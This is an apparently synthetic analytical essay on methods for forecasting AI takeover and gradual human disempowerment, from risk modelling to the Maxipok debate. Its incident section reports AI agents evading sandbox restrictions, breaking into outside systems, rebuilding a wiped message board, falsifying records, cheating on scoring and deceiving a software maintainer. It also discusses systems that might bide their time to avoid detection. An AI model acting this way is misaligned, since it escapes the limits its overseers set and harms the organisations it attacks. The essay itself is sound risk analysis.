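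Engineers have long split accidents into steps. An event tree starts from an initial event, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches on whether each safety system works. Carlsmith's argument follows one path through an event tree. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Both techniques are part of probabilistic risk assessment, which the nuclear and aerospace industries use to estimate how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do.

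Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the standard method is hard to apply to AI. It relies on dividing a system into parts with known failure rates and combining those rates, as an engineer can do with a power grid's generators, lines and transformers. Nobody can divide a modern AI system this way, and it may fail in ways its designers never imagined.

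In one method, assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. They review an AI system's abilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. They trace paths forward from these to possible harms, and other paths backward from the harms, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each estimate. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card for the system.

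Because this method records both likelihood and severity, someone could draw an exceedance curve from the results, though the bands would make it very rough. If three separate paths could lead to the same degree of harm, and each had a likelihood between 0.1% and 1%, the total could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3%. The assessment also concerns a particular AI system, while a forecast of takeover has to cover every system that people might build.

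*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps pathways for six kinds of catastrophe and treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. Each pathway runs from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model that could help make such a weapon, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. The pathways are deliberately not quantitative, so a forecaster could use them as the branches of a model but would have to supply all the probabilities and severities.

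Cybersecurity analysts already use a method called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) to estimate a distribution of losses from attacks. They estimate distributions for how often attacks occur, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack costs, then combine them by Monte Carlo simulation. But Jackson and colleagues note that methods like this were made for human attackers, whose abilities are fairly stable, and not for AI systems that act on their own and improve quickly. After a workshop with 22 experts, they reported no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. The EU's Code of Practice nevertheless directs developers to use "state of the art" methods, without defining them.

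All these methods give a probability of zero to any path nobody has listed. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) similarly criticizes the International AI Safety Report for discussing a list of risks without addressing how complete it is or how its writers should have decided what to include. Carlsmith treats his 5% as a lower bound partly because it leaves out unlisted paths. An exceedance curve built from listed paths is also too low wherever an omitted path would add to it, and gradual losses are easy to omit because no single event starts them.

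### Harm without a broken part

Some safety engineers object to event chains altogether. They use STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a machine, observes a process and acts to keep it within safe limits. An accident happens when this control is inadequate, which can happen even if every part works as its designers intended. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*.

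Suppose a company uses an AI system to report possible faults in its products, and employs people to review the reports. To save the reviewers time, the system sends only as many reports each month as they acted on the month before. If they act on 80% of the reports they receive, a reasonable rate, then after a year the system will be sending about 7% as many as at the start (0.8¹² ≈ 0.07), and managers will probably have moved most of the reviewers to other work. The company will have almost stopped checking its products. An event tree of component failures would miss this outcome, because the software has no bug and nobody has neglected their job.

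STAMP's method of hazard analysis is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. Analysts decide which losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what and with what information, and look for actions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. They then work out why a controller might take those actions. In the example, the analysts would notice that the reviewers' decisions determine what the reviewers get to see. Barrett and colleagues demonstrate their version on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to monitor online chats. Chin also recommends STPA for risks that involve feedback, and more traditional techniques for risks that follow a direct path.

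STPA identifies ways to lose control but does not estimate their probabilities, so it can't replace an event tree for that purpose. Barrett and colleagues also limit their study to simple systems with one controller. They leave systems with many interacting AI agents, and systems where nobody is in overall control, to later work, and gradual disempowerment across a whole society involves both.

### Simulating feedback

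In a dynamic model, the state of a system at each moment determines its state at the next, so the effects of a change can feed back into its causes. The 80% rule in the fault-reporting example is a very small dynamic model. A model of the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would need many more feedback loops, such as spillovers between the economy, culture and government.

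Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, simulates one such loop. Its main variable is *C*, the capacity of human institutions to challenge and change what AI systems recommend. From one year to the next,

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ (1 − δ*D*ₜ − α),

where *D* is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, δ (delta) is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and α (alpha) is a further loss that applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. As capacity falls, institutions delegate more, which makes it fall faster. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. An institution that delegated everything would therefore lose 17% of its capacity each year and have about a tenth left after 12 years.

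Sahoo assumes that recovery is no longer feasible once capacity falls below some level. Society reaches that level in 15 to 20 years with the main settings, 40 to 50 years with low rates of erosion, and 8 to 12 years with high rates. Ordinary safeguards, such as formal procedures for contesting an AI system's decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years.

The evidence behind these numbers is poor, so the simulation is useful only as an illustration of the technique. Sahoo supports the claim that cognitive skills fade by 10% to 20% a month without practice by citing a psychology paper titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory". A check against American budget data puts 2007 spending on prevention at $150 billion and also at about 86% of all federal spending, which implies a total federal budget of about $174 billion. The real budget was more than ten times larger.

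The equation also produces no distribution, because the same inputs always give the same path. A forecaster could add probabilities herself. If she gave the slow settings 30%, the main ones 50% and the fast ones 20%, the chance of reaching the critical level within 25 years would be 70%. But the equation has no term that can make capacity grow, so changing the rates changes only the date of the loss. It therefore cannot produce the recovery that Sahoo reports under a package of stronger reforms. Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios leave out the processes that hold a loss back applies fully here.

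A model with such a process can give a range of endings. In the earlier model, for example, people's response weakens as they lose influence. Suppose a forecaster thinks the initial strength of the response, *c*, is equally likely to be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. She draws a value of *c*, starts with no loss, runs the model until the loss stops changing, and repeats.

| Final loss of influence | Probability of at least this much loss |
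|---|---|
| 10% | 58% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 100% | 34% |

If *c* is below about 0.24, the loss becomes total. Otherwise it settles between 5% and 29%. The forecaster spread her probability evenly over the strength of the response, but no run ends with a loss between 29% and 100%. This gap comes from the feedback in the model, and she would have found it with a chain of fixed probabilities only if she had already known to put it there.

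She can also add random events. With *c* at 0.30, the point of no return is still a loss of 54%. If a shock large enough to push the loss past that point had a 1% chance of happening each year, the society would have a 39% chance of passing it within 50 years.

The results are very sensitive to the invented range for *c*. If it ran from 0.24 to 0.64 instead of from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of total loss without shocks would fall from 34% to zero. Finding out which range is closer to the truth would take evidence of how strongly people respond when they begin to lose influence to AI, which more simulation can't provide.

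## Estimates from incidents and measured use

No AI takeover has happened, so anyone who estimates only its probability has almost no direct evidence. But smaller losses of control have happened, and they are evidence about the less severe end of a distribution over outcomes. Several in 2026 involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

### Break-ins by AI agents

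The largest case began as a test of how well OpenAI's models could attack software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and broke into parts of its research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

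*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on an inquiry by staff of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of these joined an attack. Most were trying to cheat. Many had tasks with no solution, and they hoped to find out how the test was scored. Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, but over 90% of those active on the board as it grew joined in. The attack did not improve their results because they had misunderstood the scoring.

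The known harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, though the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Schneier (2026) writes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the customer content accessed consisted of five datasets, apparently connected with the test.

The intrusion lasted about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, and ended after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The problem inside OpenAI lasted much longer. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, and later that month one team noticed such messages and forbidden internet access. In early July, engineers repairing an outage wiped the agents' message board as a side effect, but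 agents had built another by 8 July. OpenAI began stopping the runs after a security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first note.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting website removed it about an hour later.

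Anthropic sees these incidents more as an operational failure than as a failure of the models' aims. That fits the third incident, in which the model stopped by itself once it concluded its target was real. It fits the first less well, because that model recognised the target as real and carried on. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began and identified all three incidents the next day. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

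In the third case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got past the blocks on a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. It reached aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". By comparison, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists a 2024 breach at a prescription company that exposed the details of about 12.9 million people.

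The government's own systems had missed the intrusion. According to the dates in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to tell the government.

### What 122 test runs can show

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking challenge 122 times on seven models in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

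AISI's ten runs in 122 is about 1 in 12, while Anthropic's six in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The first rate is over 1,900 times the second, although one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, appears in both sets of incidents. Part of the gap comes from what each organisation counted, since Anthropic looked for access to real systems and AISI also counted failed attempts to deceive people. Differences between the tests probably explain more of the remaining gap than differences between the models do.

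AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. It hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Some runs also had faulty instructions, which led the agent to believe the task had no legitimate solution. Few ordinary users would create all these conditions at once.

The 122 runs were not independent either, because one agent left accounts and files that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. If the runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about 5% to 14%. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none.

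In a test based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. A forecaster might try to correct for AISI's test conditions by dividing its rate by 100, which gives about 1 in 1,200. The result still isn't a rate for ordinary use, because the factor comes from a different test and most people never ask an AI system to break into anything.

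Even a very low rate could produce many incidents. If agents performed a billion tasks a year and one in a million went wrong this way, there would be 1,000 incidents. AISI's result shows that current models can behave like this without anyone telling them to, but it can't show whether the true rate is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

### Where the incidents fall on the severity scale

None of the disclosures gives a cost in dollars. On the scale that Stix and colleagues devised, an event must cost $1.4 billion, which scores 62, to rank above the lowest class, "deviation". Nothing in the published accounts suggests a loss of that size, and even a loss of $100 million would score only 54. All four cases are therefore almost certainly deviations, and a forecaster who recorded only events above that boundary would record none of them for 2026.

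| Case | Known reach or harm | Time from first known action to detection or shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face and OpenAI | Internal systems, credentials and five customer datasets | 4.5 days at Hugging Face, 68 days at OpenAI |
| Anthropic's tests | Three organisations, several hundred rows of data, harmful software on 15 systems | Roughly three to four months for the earliest |
| Medicare website | Aggregate statistics and internal file names | 54 days |
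| AISI's tests | Attempts to deceive people and spread malicious code, with no known harm | About three days |

The Hugging Face case fits this class poorly in one respect. Stix and colleagues describe deviations as relatively easy to contain, but the agents rebuilt their message board after engineers wiped it and were still breaking into OpenAI's systems six days after Hugging Face shut them out. If the scale measured persistence separately from cost, this case would rank well above the Medicare one.

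### Signs of slow loss

Gradual disempowerment doesn't require any AI system to disobey, so break-ins are poor evidence about it, and better evidence has to come from ordinary use. In early 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published a study of about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used an automated, privacy-preserving method to look for conversations that could disempower users by leading them to believe false things about the world, adopt value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. For example, a user might ask Claude to write an emotional message to her partner, then send it unchanged.

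A study of chatbot conversations found severe potential for disempowerment in fewer than one in a thousand, with higher rates in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in a thousand would mean 100,000 a day. The study measured risk to users, and usually could not establish whether they changed their beliefs or regretted what they did. A person who lets a chatbot settle a quarrel with her partner also doesn't reduce humanity's say over its future by doing so, so the results can't be converted into a percentage of human influence lost.

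Two other findings are more useful for forecasting the path. Conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common over the period studied, and users rated them more favourably than other conversations. If people like the interactions that weaken their judgement, they will be slower to push back, and the earlier models of public resistance depend heavily on how strongly they do.

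The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack is an example of dependence on AI. Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and they had to defer substantially to that analysis. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. But they could not have done a similar investigation in six days without AI. People wrote the conclusions, so a count of human decisions would show no loss here, even though those people depended on AI for much of what they knew.

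National statistics are too coarse to detect this kind of change. The closest long-running indicator is labour's share of income, which has the weaknesses described earlier. No official statistic measures the share of important decisions that people make.

### From small events to large ones

Insurers and geologists often have to estimate the frequency of disasters larger than any on record. One method is to fit a power law, a formula in which the number of events falls by the same factor each time their size grows tenfold. Earthquakes roughly follow such a law when geologists measure them by the energy released. Let *N*(*x*) be the number of events a year that do at least *x* dollars of damage. Then

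*N*(*x*) = *N*(*x*₀) × (*x*/*x*₀)^(−α),

where *x*₀ is a size for which the frequency is known and α (alpha) is the exponent. A smaller exponent means that large events are less rare relative to small ones.

None of the incidents above has a published cost, so suppose that one AI incident a year does at least $100 million of damage. An event of $1 trillion is 10,000 times larger, so with an exponent of 1 its yearly rate is 1 in 10,000. With an exponent of 0.7 it is 10,000^(−0.7), or about 1 in 630.

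| Exponent | Yearly rate above $1 billion | Above $1 trillion | Above $550 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 630 | 1 in 52,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5.5 million |
| 1.3 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 580 million |

The last column uses Stix and colleagues' figure for human extinction. The values for the three exponents differ by a factor of only four in the first column but about 11,000 in the last.

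The exponent also affects whether a single probability is a good summary. If the exponent is 1, events between $100 million and $1 billion do as much damage in total as events between $100 billion and $1 trillion, because the larger events are 1,000 times as damaging but 1,000 times as rare. If it is 0.7, each tenfold range does about twice as much damage as the range below it, so the largest disasters dominate the expected damage and a yes-or-no estimate with a high threshold captures much of it. If it is 1.3, each range does about half as much damage as the one below, and such an estimate leaves out most of the damage.

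A few events can't determine the exponent accurately. If an analyst fits an exponent of 1 to ten events, the standard error is about 1/√10, or 0.32. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.6, so the yearly rate of events above $1 trillion could be between 1 in 40 and 1 in 2.5 million. With a hundred events, the interval would narrow to between 0.8 and 1.2, and the rate would be between about 1 in 1,600 and 1 in 63,000.

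Small incidents are also easy to miss, which can make catastrophe look much more likely than it is. Suppose that in one year 1,000 incidents cost at least $1 million, and ten of those cost at least $100 million. The number falls a hundredfold as the cost rises a hundredfold, so the exponent is 1. If companies report only 100 of the 1,000, including the ten largest, the number seems to fall only tenfold, and an analyst will fit an exponent of 0.5. She will then estimate the yearly rate of incidents above $1 trillion at 1 in 10, when the true rate is 1 in 1,000.

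In the 2026 cases, Anthropic found its three incidents only because it went back through old transcripts, and OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion during a similar review. If more companies search their records, the number of known incidents will rise even if agents behave no worse.

### Whether takeover belongs on the same curve

Extending a power law beyond the data is justified only if large events come from the same process as small ones. That is plausible for earthquakes, because the same movements of rock cause small and large ones, but much less plausible for AI takeover, which would probably require systems far more capable than the agents of 2026.

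Those systems might also choose when to misbehave. Carlsmith's reasoning about when it is rational to seek power implies that a system that wants power but expects to lose has a reason to wait. It would follow instructions and pass its tests until it was strong enough to win, so it would not appear in the incident data before then. Suppose the fitted curve gives a takeover rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, and systems that wait add a risk of 1 in 100. The total is about 1.01%, and the curve accounts for only a hundredth of it, so knowing the exponent exactly would hardly change the estimate.

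A fall in the number of incidents might not mean that the danger has fallen. Developers can train models until the visible misbehaviour stops. This could make the models more trustworthy, which would reduce the risk both from models that misbehave openly and from those that wait for a better opportunity. But if the training only taught models to avoid detection, recorded incidents would fall while the risk from the models that wait stayed the same or grew.

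The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed the attack openly in their reasoning and were trying to pass a test, so they don't look like systems that were biding their time. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But agents had falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The agents meant to fool an automated scorer, and the cases the investigators found were small and obvious, though the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Their inquiry did not cover whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, which anyone extrapolating from this incident to a takeover would most need to know.

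The two processes could also be connected. Agents that hid inside an AI company's systems only to cheat on tests might remain there for months and recruit more capable models as the company trained them. A takeover that grew this way would begin as an ordinary incident and might be on the curve after all. No evidence so far shows how likely such growth is.

### Precursors and recovery

Someone who accepts this objection can still learn from small incidents by treating them as precursors, events that could have led to something worse. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this for reactors. For each serious fault, its analysts estimate the probability that the fault would have led to core damage if other safety systems had also failed. Adding up these probabilities gives a rate for an accident that has rarely happened.

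METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of growing into a takeover, the total risk from all 44 was about 0.44%. If each had a 1 in 10 million chance, the total was 0.00044%. The incidents give the number of precursors, but the chance of escalation has to come from judgement or a causal model. The count will also keep changing. In September, OpenAI revealed six more cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

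The incidents are better evidence about recovery, and they show that detection took far longer than shutdown. AISI stopped all its runs within about an hour of its security alert, but by then the agents had been acting outside their limits for about three days. Anthropic suspended its tests on the first day of its review, months after the earliest break-in. OpenAI calculates that its present monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face, but the system was not running on those tests.

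A forecaster could use these delays in a model with separate probabilities of detecting a failure and of stopping it. She should treat the shutdown times as optimistic for more capable systems, because the agents in these incidents made little effort to keep themselves running. AISI found that none had tried to break out of its sandbox, and Anthropic saw no model try to copy itself elsewhere. A system that had spread to computers its developer didn't control could not be stopped in an hour.

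She would also have to account for what people learn from incidents. After the attack, OpenAI extended its monitoring to more of its tests and told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alerts were false. Its disclosure led Anthropic to conduct a review, which found break-ins that the victims had not noticed. Jedlička thinks gradual scenarios leave out this kind of public and institutional response, though it came after two months of missed warnings at OpenAI. If companies detect later incidents within hours while agents become more capable, she should raise her estimate of how well people can recover from a partial loss of control, and she should lower it if the delays grow.

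## What the choice changes in decisions

A forecast of how well people recover from partial losses of control will affect a decision only if the decision takes partial losses into account. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) quotes Bostrom, who introduced the term "existential risk", on when partial losses matter less. He wrote that the concept works best when most of the probable futures are either very good or very bad, with a clear gap between the two groups, and that it would be less useful if many plausible scenarios varied continuously in how good they were.

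### Maxipok

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) recommends that people who want to do good impartially maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Bostrom calls this rule Maxipok. Someone who follows it needs only one probability for each policy she compares.

Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers into six types by how many people they affect and how badly, and counted only the type that is both global and terminal as existential. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, calls this threshold callous towards the victims of lesser disasters and says it "sets the bar too high to be a useful measure".

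MacAskill and Assadi accept, for the sake of argument, that the long-term future matters most, but argue that people can improve it in ways other than preventing existential catastrophe. For example, governments could add clauses to AI treaties that require later generations to renew them, or prevent any single company or country from controlling AGI. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Beckstead had already argued that Bostrom's reasoning did not favour reducing existential risk over other actions that affect humanity's long-term potential.

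To compare the two kinds of action, MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if people avoid it, with the value of a catastrophe set at zero. The subscript *x* stands for the action and *b* for a baseline in which the decision-maker wastes her time or money. The change in expected value is

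(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) · *K*_b + *P*ₓ · (*K*ₓ − *K*_b).

The first term is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making the surviving futures better. Maxipok takes account of only the first.

In their main example, terrorists may soon have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If *K*_b is 1, the change in expected value is

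(1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04.

The world government makes the future worse on average, but someone who follows Maxipok will support it, because the chance of an OK outcome rises from 99% to 100%.

Whether a policy is worth adopting depends on the size of the danger. If it removes a risk of *q* and lowers the value of every surviving future by a fraction *c*, expected value changes by *q* − *c*. The same world government would be worth having if the risk of extinction were above 5%.

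The result also depends on the 5% loss being certain and small, because a yes-or-no measure misses only moderate losses. Suppose the world government instead had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny that destroyed all future value, and otherwise did no harm. The expected value would again be 0.95, but the chance of an OK outcome would fall from 99% to 95%, so Maxipok would count against the plan.

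The formula also shows why pessimists about AI have less reason to work on improving the surviving futures. Someone who puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 90% should be indifferent between raising it by one percentage point and making the surviving futures 1.1% better. For someone who puts it at 10%, the same percentage point is worth as much as a 10% improvement, because the improvement is less likely to matter.

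### Dichotomy

Maxipok would be justified if the value of the future were all or nothing, a claim MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the difference humanity's descendants make to the value of the universe is either close to zero or very high, with little probability in between, and no action can move outcomes out of these two clusters. Maxipok follows from Dichotomy only if people can also change the probability of the bad cluster and differences within each cluster are small.

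Dichotomy is about how valuable the future will be, while most of the argument about takeover is about how much control humans will keep. If AI systems took all power, humans would have no control, but the future might be wonderful, worthless or terrible depending on the systems' goals. Evidence that humans will keep either nearly all control or almost none is therefore not enough to establish Dichotomy.

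One defence of Dichotomy is that any civilisation that reaches 1% of the possible value might, given enough time, work out what is good and reach 90%. Growing wealth might help, because even people with weak moral concern may give away most of a large fortune. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln *x* + 0.001*y*, where *x* is what she spends on herself and *y* is what she spends on moral causes. She will spend her first 1,000 units on herself and the rest on moral causes, so with a fortune of a million units she will give away 99.9% of it.

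MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Rich people could also pursue mistaken moral causes, such as building endless temples to a favoured god. Some selfish desires, such as living as long as possible or collecting star systems as a hobby, are just as hard to satisfy as moral ones.

Another defence is that value has an upper limit, and nearly every decent future comes close to it. Many people would regard a world of a hundred billion happy, free people as about as good as a future could be, and would not give it up for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. One way to represent this view is to set the value of a future equal to tanh(*W*), where *W* is total wellbeing, so that value never exceeds 1. A future with 2 units of wellbeing has a value of 0.96, and one with 10 units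 is about 4% better.

The limit on goodness has to be low enough for most futures to approach it, but high enough that the world has not already reached it. MacAskill and Assadi also find it implausible that badness has a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If badness has no limit, bad futures can differ enormously from one another. With some 10²² star systems within reach, even a tiny chance that someone fills them with suffering could outweigh everything good about survival. On this view, it might be better for humanity to die out, contrary to what followers of Maxipok intend.

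The remaining defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of a unit of energy may produce over a thousand times as much value as almost any other likely use. Civilisation would then achieve nearly all the value it could if it found that use, and almost none otherwise. A little evidence suggests that experiences vary this much. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about whether the best use is so much more valuable, but deny that this would do much to support Dichotomy.

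### Divided resources and uncertainty

Their reason is that different groups may end up with different shares of the universe's resources. If a group that has found the best use for these resources controls 30% of them and everyone else uses theirs badly, the future will have about 30% of its possible value. The share could be anything from 0% to 100%, and people today might be able to raise it slightly by influencing who holds power when space settlement begins.

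This argument works best if there are only a few groups. Suppose 10,000 groups of equal size each have an independent 30% chance of finding the best use. The share of resources used well will then almost certainly lie between 29% and 31%, so futures would again fall into two clusters, one near zero after a catastrophe and one near 30%. Maxipok would still not be justified if some policy could raise each group's chance from 30% to 33%, because every surviving future would then be about 10% better. Such a policy might be hard to find, because it would have to change what thousands of separate groups did.

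MacAskill and Assadi also argue from uncertainty about whether civilisations converge, whether value has a limit, and how much better the best uses of resources are. A person who gives some weight to an all-or-nothing distribution and some to a spread-out one should average them, and the average is not all-or-nothing. However, this argument does not establish how much weight intermediate outcomes deserve. If she is 80% confident in Dichotomy, a policy that makes surviving futures 5% better if Dichotomy is false, and no better if it is true, improves them by 1% on average.

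The middle would matter even less if far more were at stake in the worlds where Dichotomy is true. MacAskill and Assadi answer that philosophers have no agreed way to compare amounts of value between moral theories. Someone who gave extra weight to theories with higher stakes would also have no good place to stop. A theory on which the best use of resources is 100,000 times better than the rest would outweigh one on which it is 1,000 times better, and a still more extreme theory would outweigh both.

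A person could reject Dichotomy and still prefer Maxipok if she thought that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects, and that the effects of dictatorships and wars might all fade eventually. But if only the extinction of civilisation has lasting effects, the rule should be to prevent the extinction of civilisation. MacAskill and Assadi point out that this rule would not support work on AI alignment, because if AI systems killed everyone and carried on, a civilisation that began with humans would still exist.

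They think other effects could last too. An AI system assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself, keep backups and check its goals against the original indefinitely. Star systems might also be easy to defend, so the first division of space could be permanent. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. A dictator might need to stay in power for only ten years if he could use that time to secure another twenty, and AGI arrived during those twenty.

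### A weaker version of the claim

In a forum discussion of the argument, collected in *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, the researcher Cotton-Barratt objected that MacAskill and Assadi had criticized too strong a version of Maxipok. He regards Maxipok as a rule of thumb and would judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, so one failure, such as the world government case, does not make it a bad rule. MacAskill and Assadi had shown that better actions might exist, but he wanted practical guidance for finding them.

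Cotton-Barratt found a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. He suggested that most things that could lock in a worse future would leave it less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. They would then be existential catastrophes, so people working to prevent catastrophe would already be trying to prevent them. He allowed for exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

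Suppose nine out of ten lock-ins leave the future with 5% of its value and the tenth leaves it with 50%. The average loss is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905, and the severe cases account for about 94% of it. A yes-or-no measure would then be a good guide to the overall danger of lock-in. But a government that relied on it could still misjudge a treaty whose main effect was a moderate, permanent loss.

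Even if outcomes cluster, one probability may not be enough to guide decisions. *Beyond Maxipok* sketches a distribution in which futures cluster as worthless, great or, less probably, hellish. Mediocre futures of comparatively little value lie between these, and futures with a middling share of the best or worst are unlikely. The paper argues that great futures almost certainly require good collective decision-making, which survival alone doesn't guarantee. It therefore sets two targets, avoiding catastrophe and reaching a state in which people reflect well on what to do next. Suppose the chances are 20% for catastrophe, 50% for a mediocre future and 30% for a great one. Halving the chance of catastrophe would raise the chance of a great future only to 33.75%, if the ratio of great to mediocre futures stayed the same.

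### Drawing a line through a continuous quantity

A person who follows Maxipok must first decide what counts as a catastrophe. Extinction is a fairly clear criterion, but Greaves finds it too narrow, because a permanent worldwide tyranny could be about as bad. Among the definitions based on lost value that she therefore considers, one counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it reduces the expected value of humanity's future by more than a fraction α of what immediate, painless extinction would take away.

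Lost value can be of any size, so a definition based on it needs a cut-off. Greaves says only that this cut-off, α, should be large, and that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable. An event that destroyed 60% of the expected value would be a catastrophe if α were 50%, but not if it were 90%. She finds this vagueness desirable because the concept is vague in the same way. That is a fair defence of the concept, but a government acting on the definition must still pick a number.

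The yes-or-no definition also requires probabilities for many outcomes, though people who use it may never write them down. In one of Greaves's examples, a dictatorship takes over the world and has a 99% chance of lasting until humanity dies out. People might yet overthrow it, so humanity could still reach its best possible future, but the expected value of the future has collapsed. Greaves thinks this should count as a catastrophe. To reach that verdict, someone has to average over the ways the dictatorship might end.

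Defining catastrophe by what eventually happens would avoid this averaging, but nobody could apply the definition in time to make decisions. If the dictatorship fell after ten years, its seizure of power would turn out not to have been an existential catastrophe, but people deciding in the first year whether to resist it would not know that.

### Measures that a yes-or-no test misjudges

Suppose there is a 20% chance that humans will lose half of their influence to AI and regain it after 30 years. A programme that trained people to run hospitals and power grids without AI might shorten the loss to five years. If it did, it would prevent five years of serious loss on average (0.20 × 25). An official who estimates the whole distribution, including how long losses last, would count this benefit, but one who counts only permanent, near-total losses would give the programme no credit because people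 recover either way.

Those five years matter a great deal to the people alive at the time, but very little to someone who gives equal weight to each of the next million years. But a longer loss may be more likely to become permanent. If there is a 2% chance each year that AI systems permanently take the remaining influence, the chance of total loss is 45% over 30 years and 10% over five. The programme would then cut the overall risk of a takeover by this route from about 9% to 2%. It would look worthless on a yes-or-no test only if the official had ignored how partial losses can become total.

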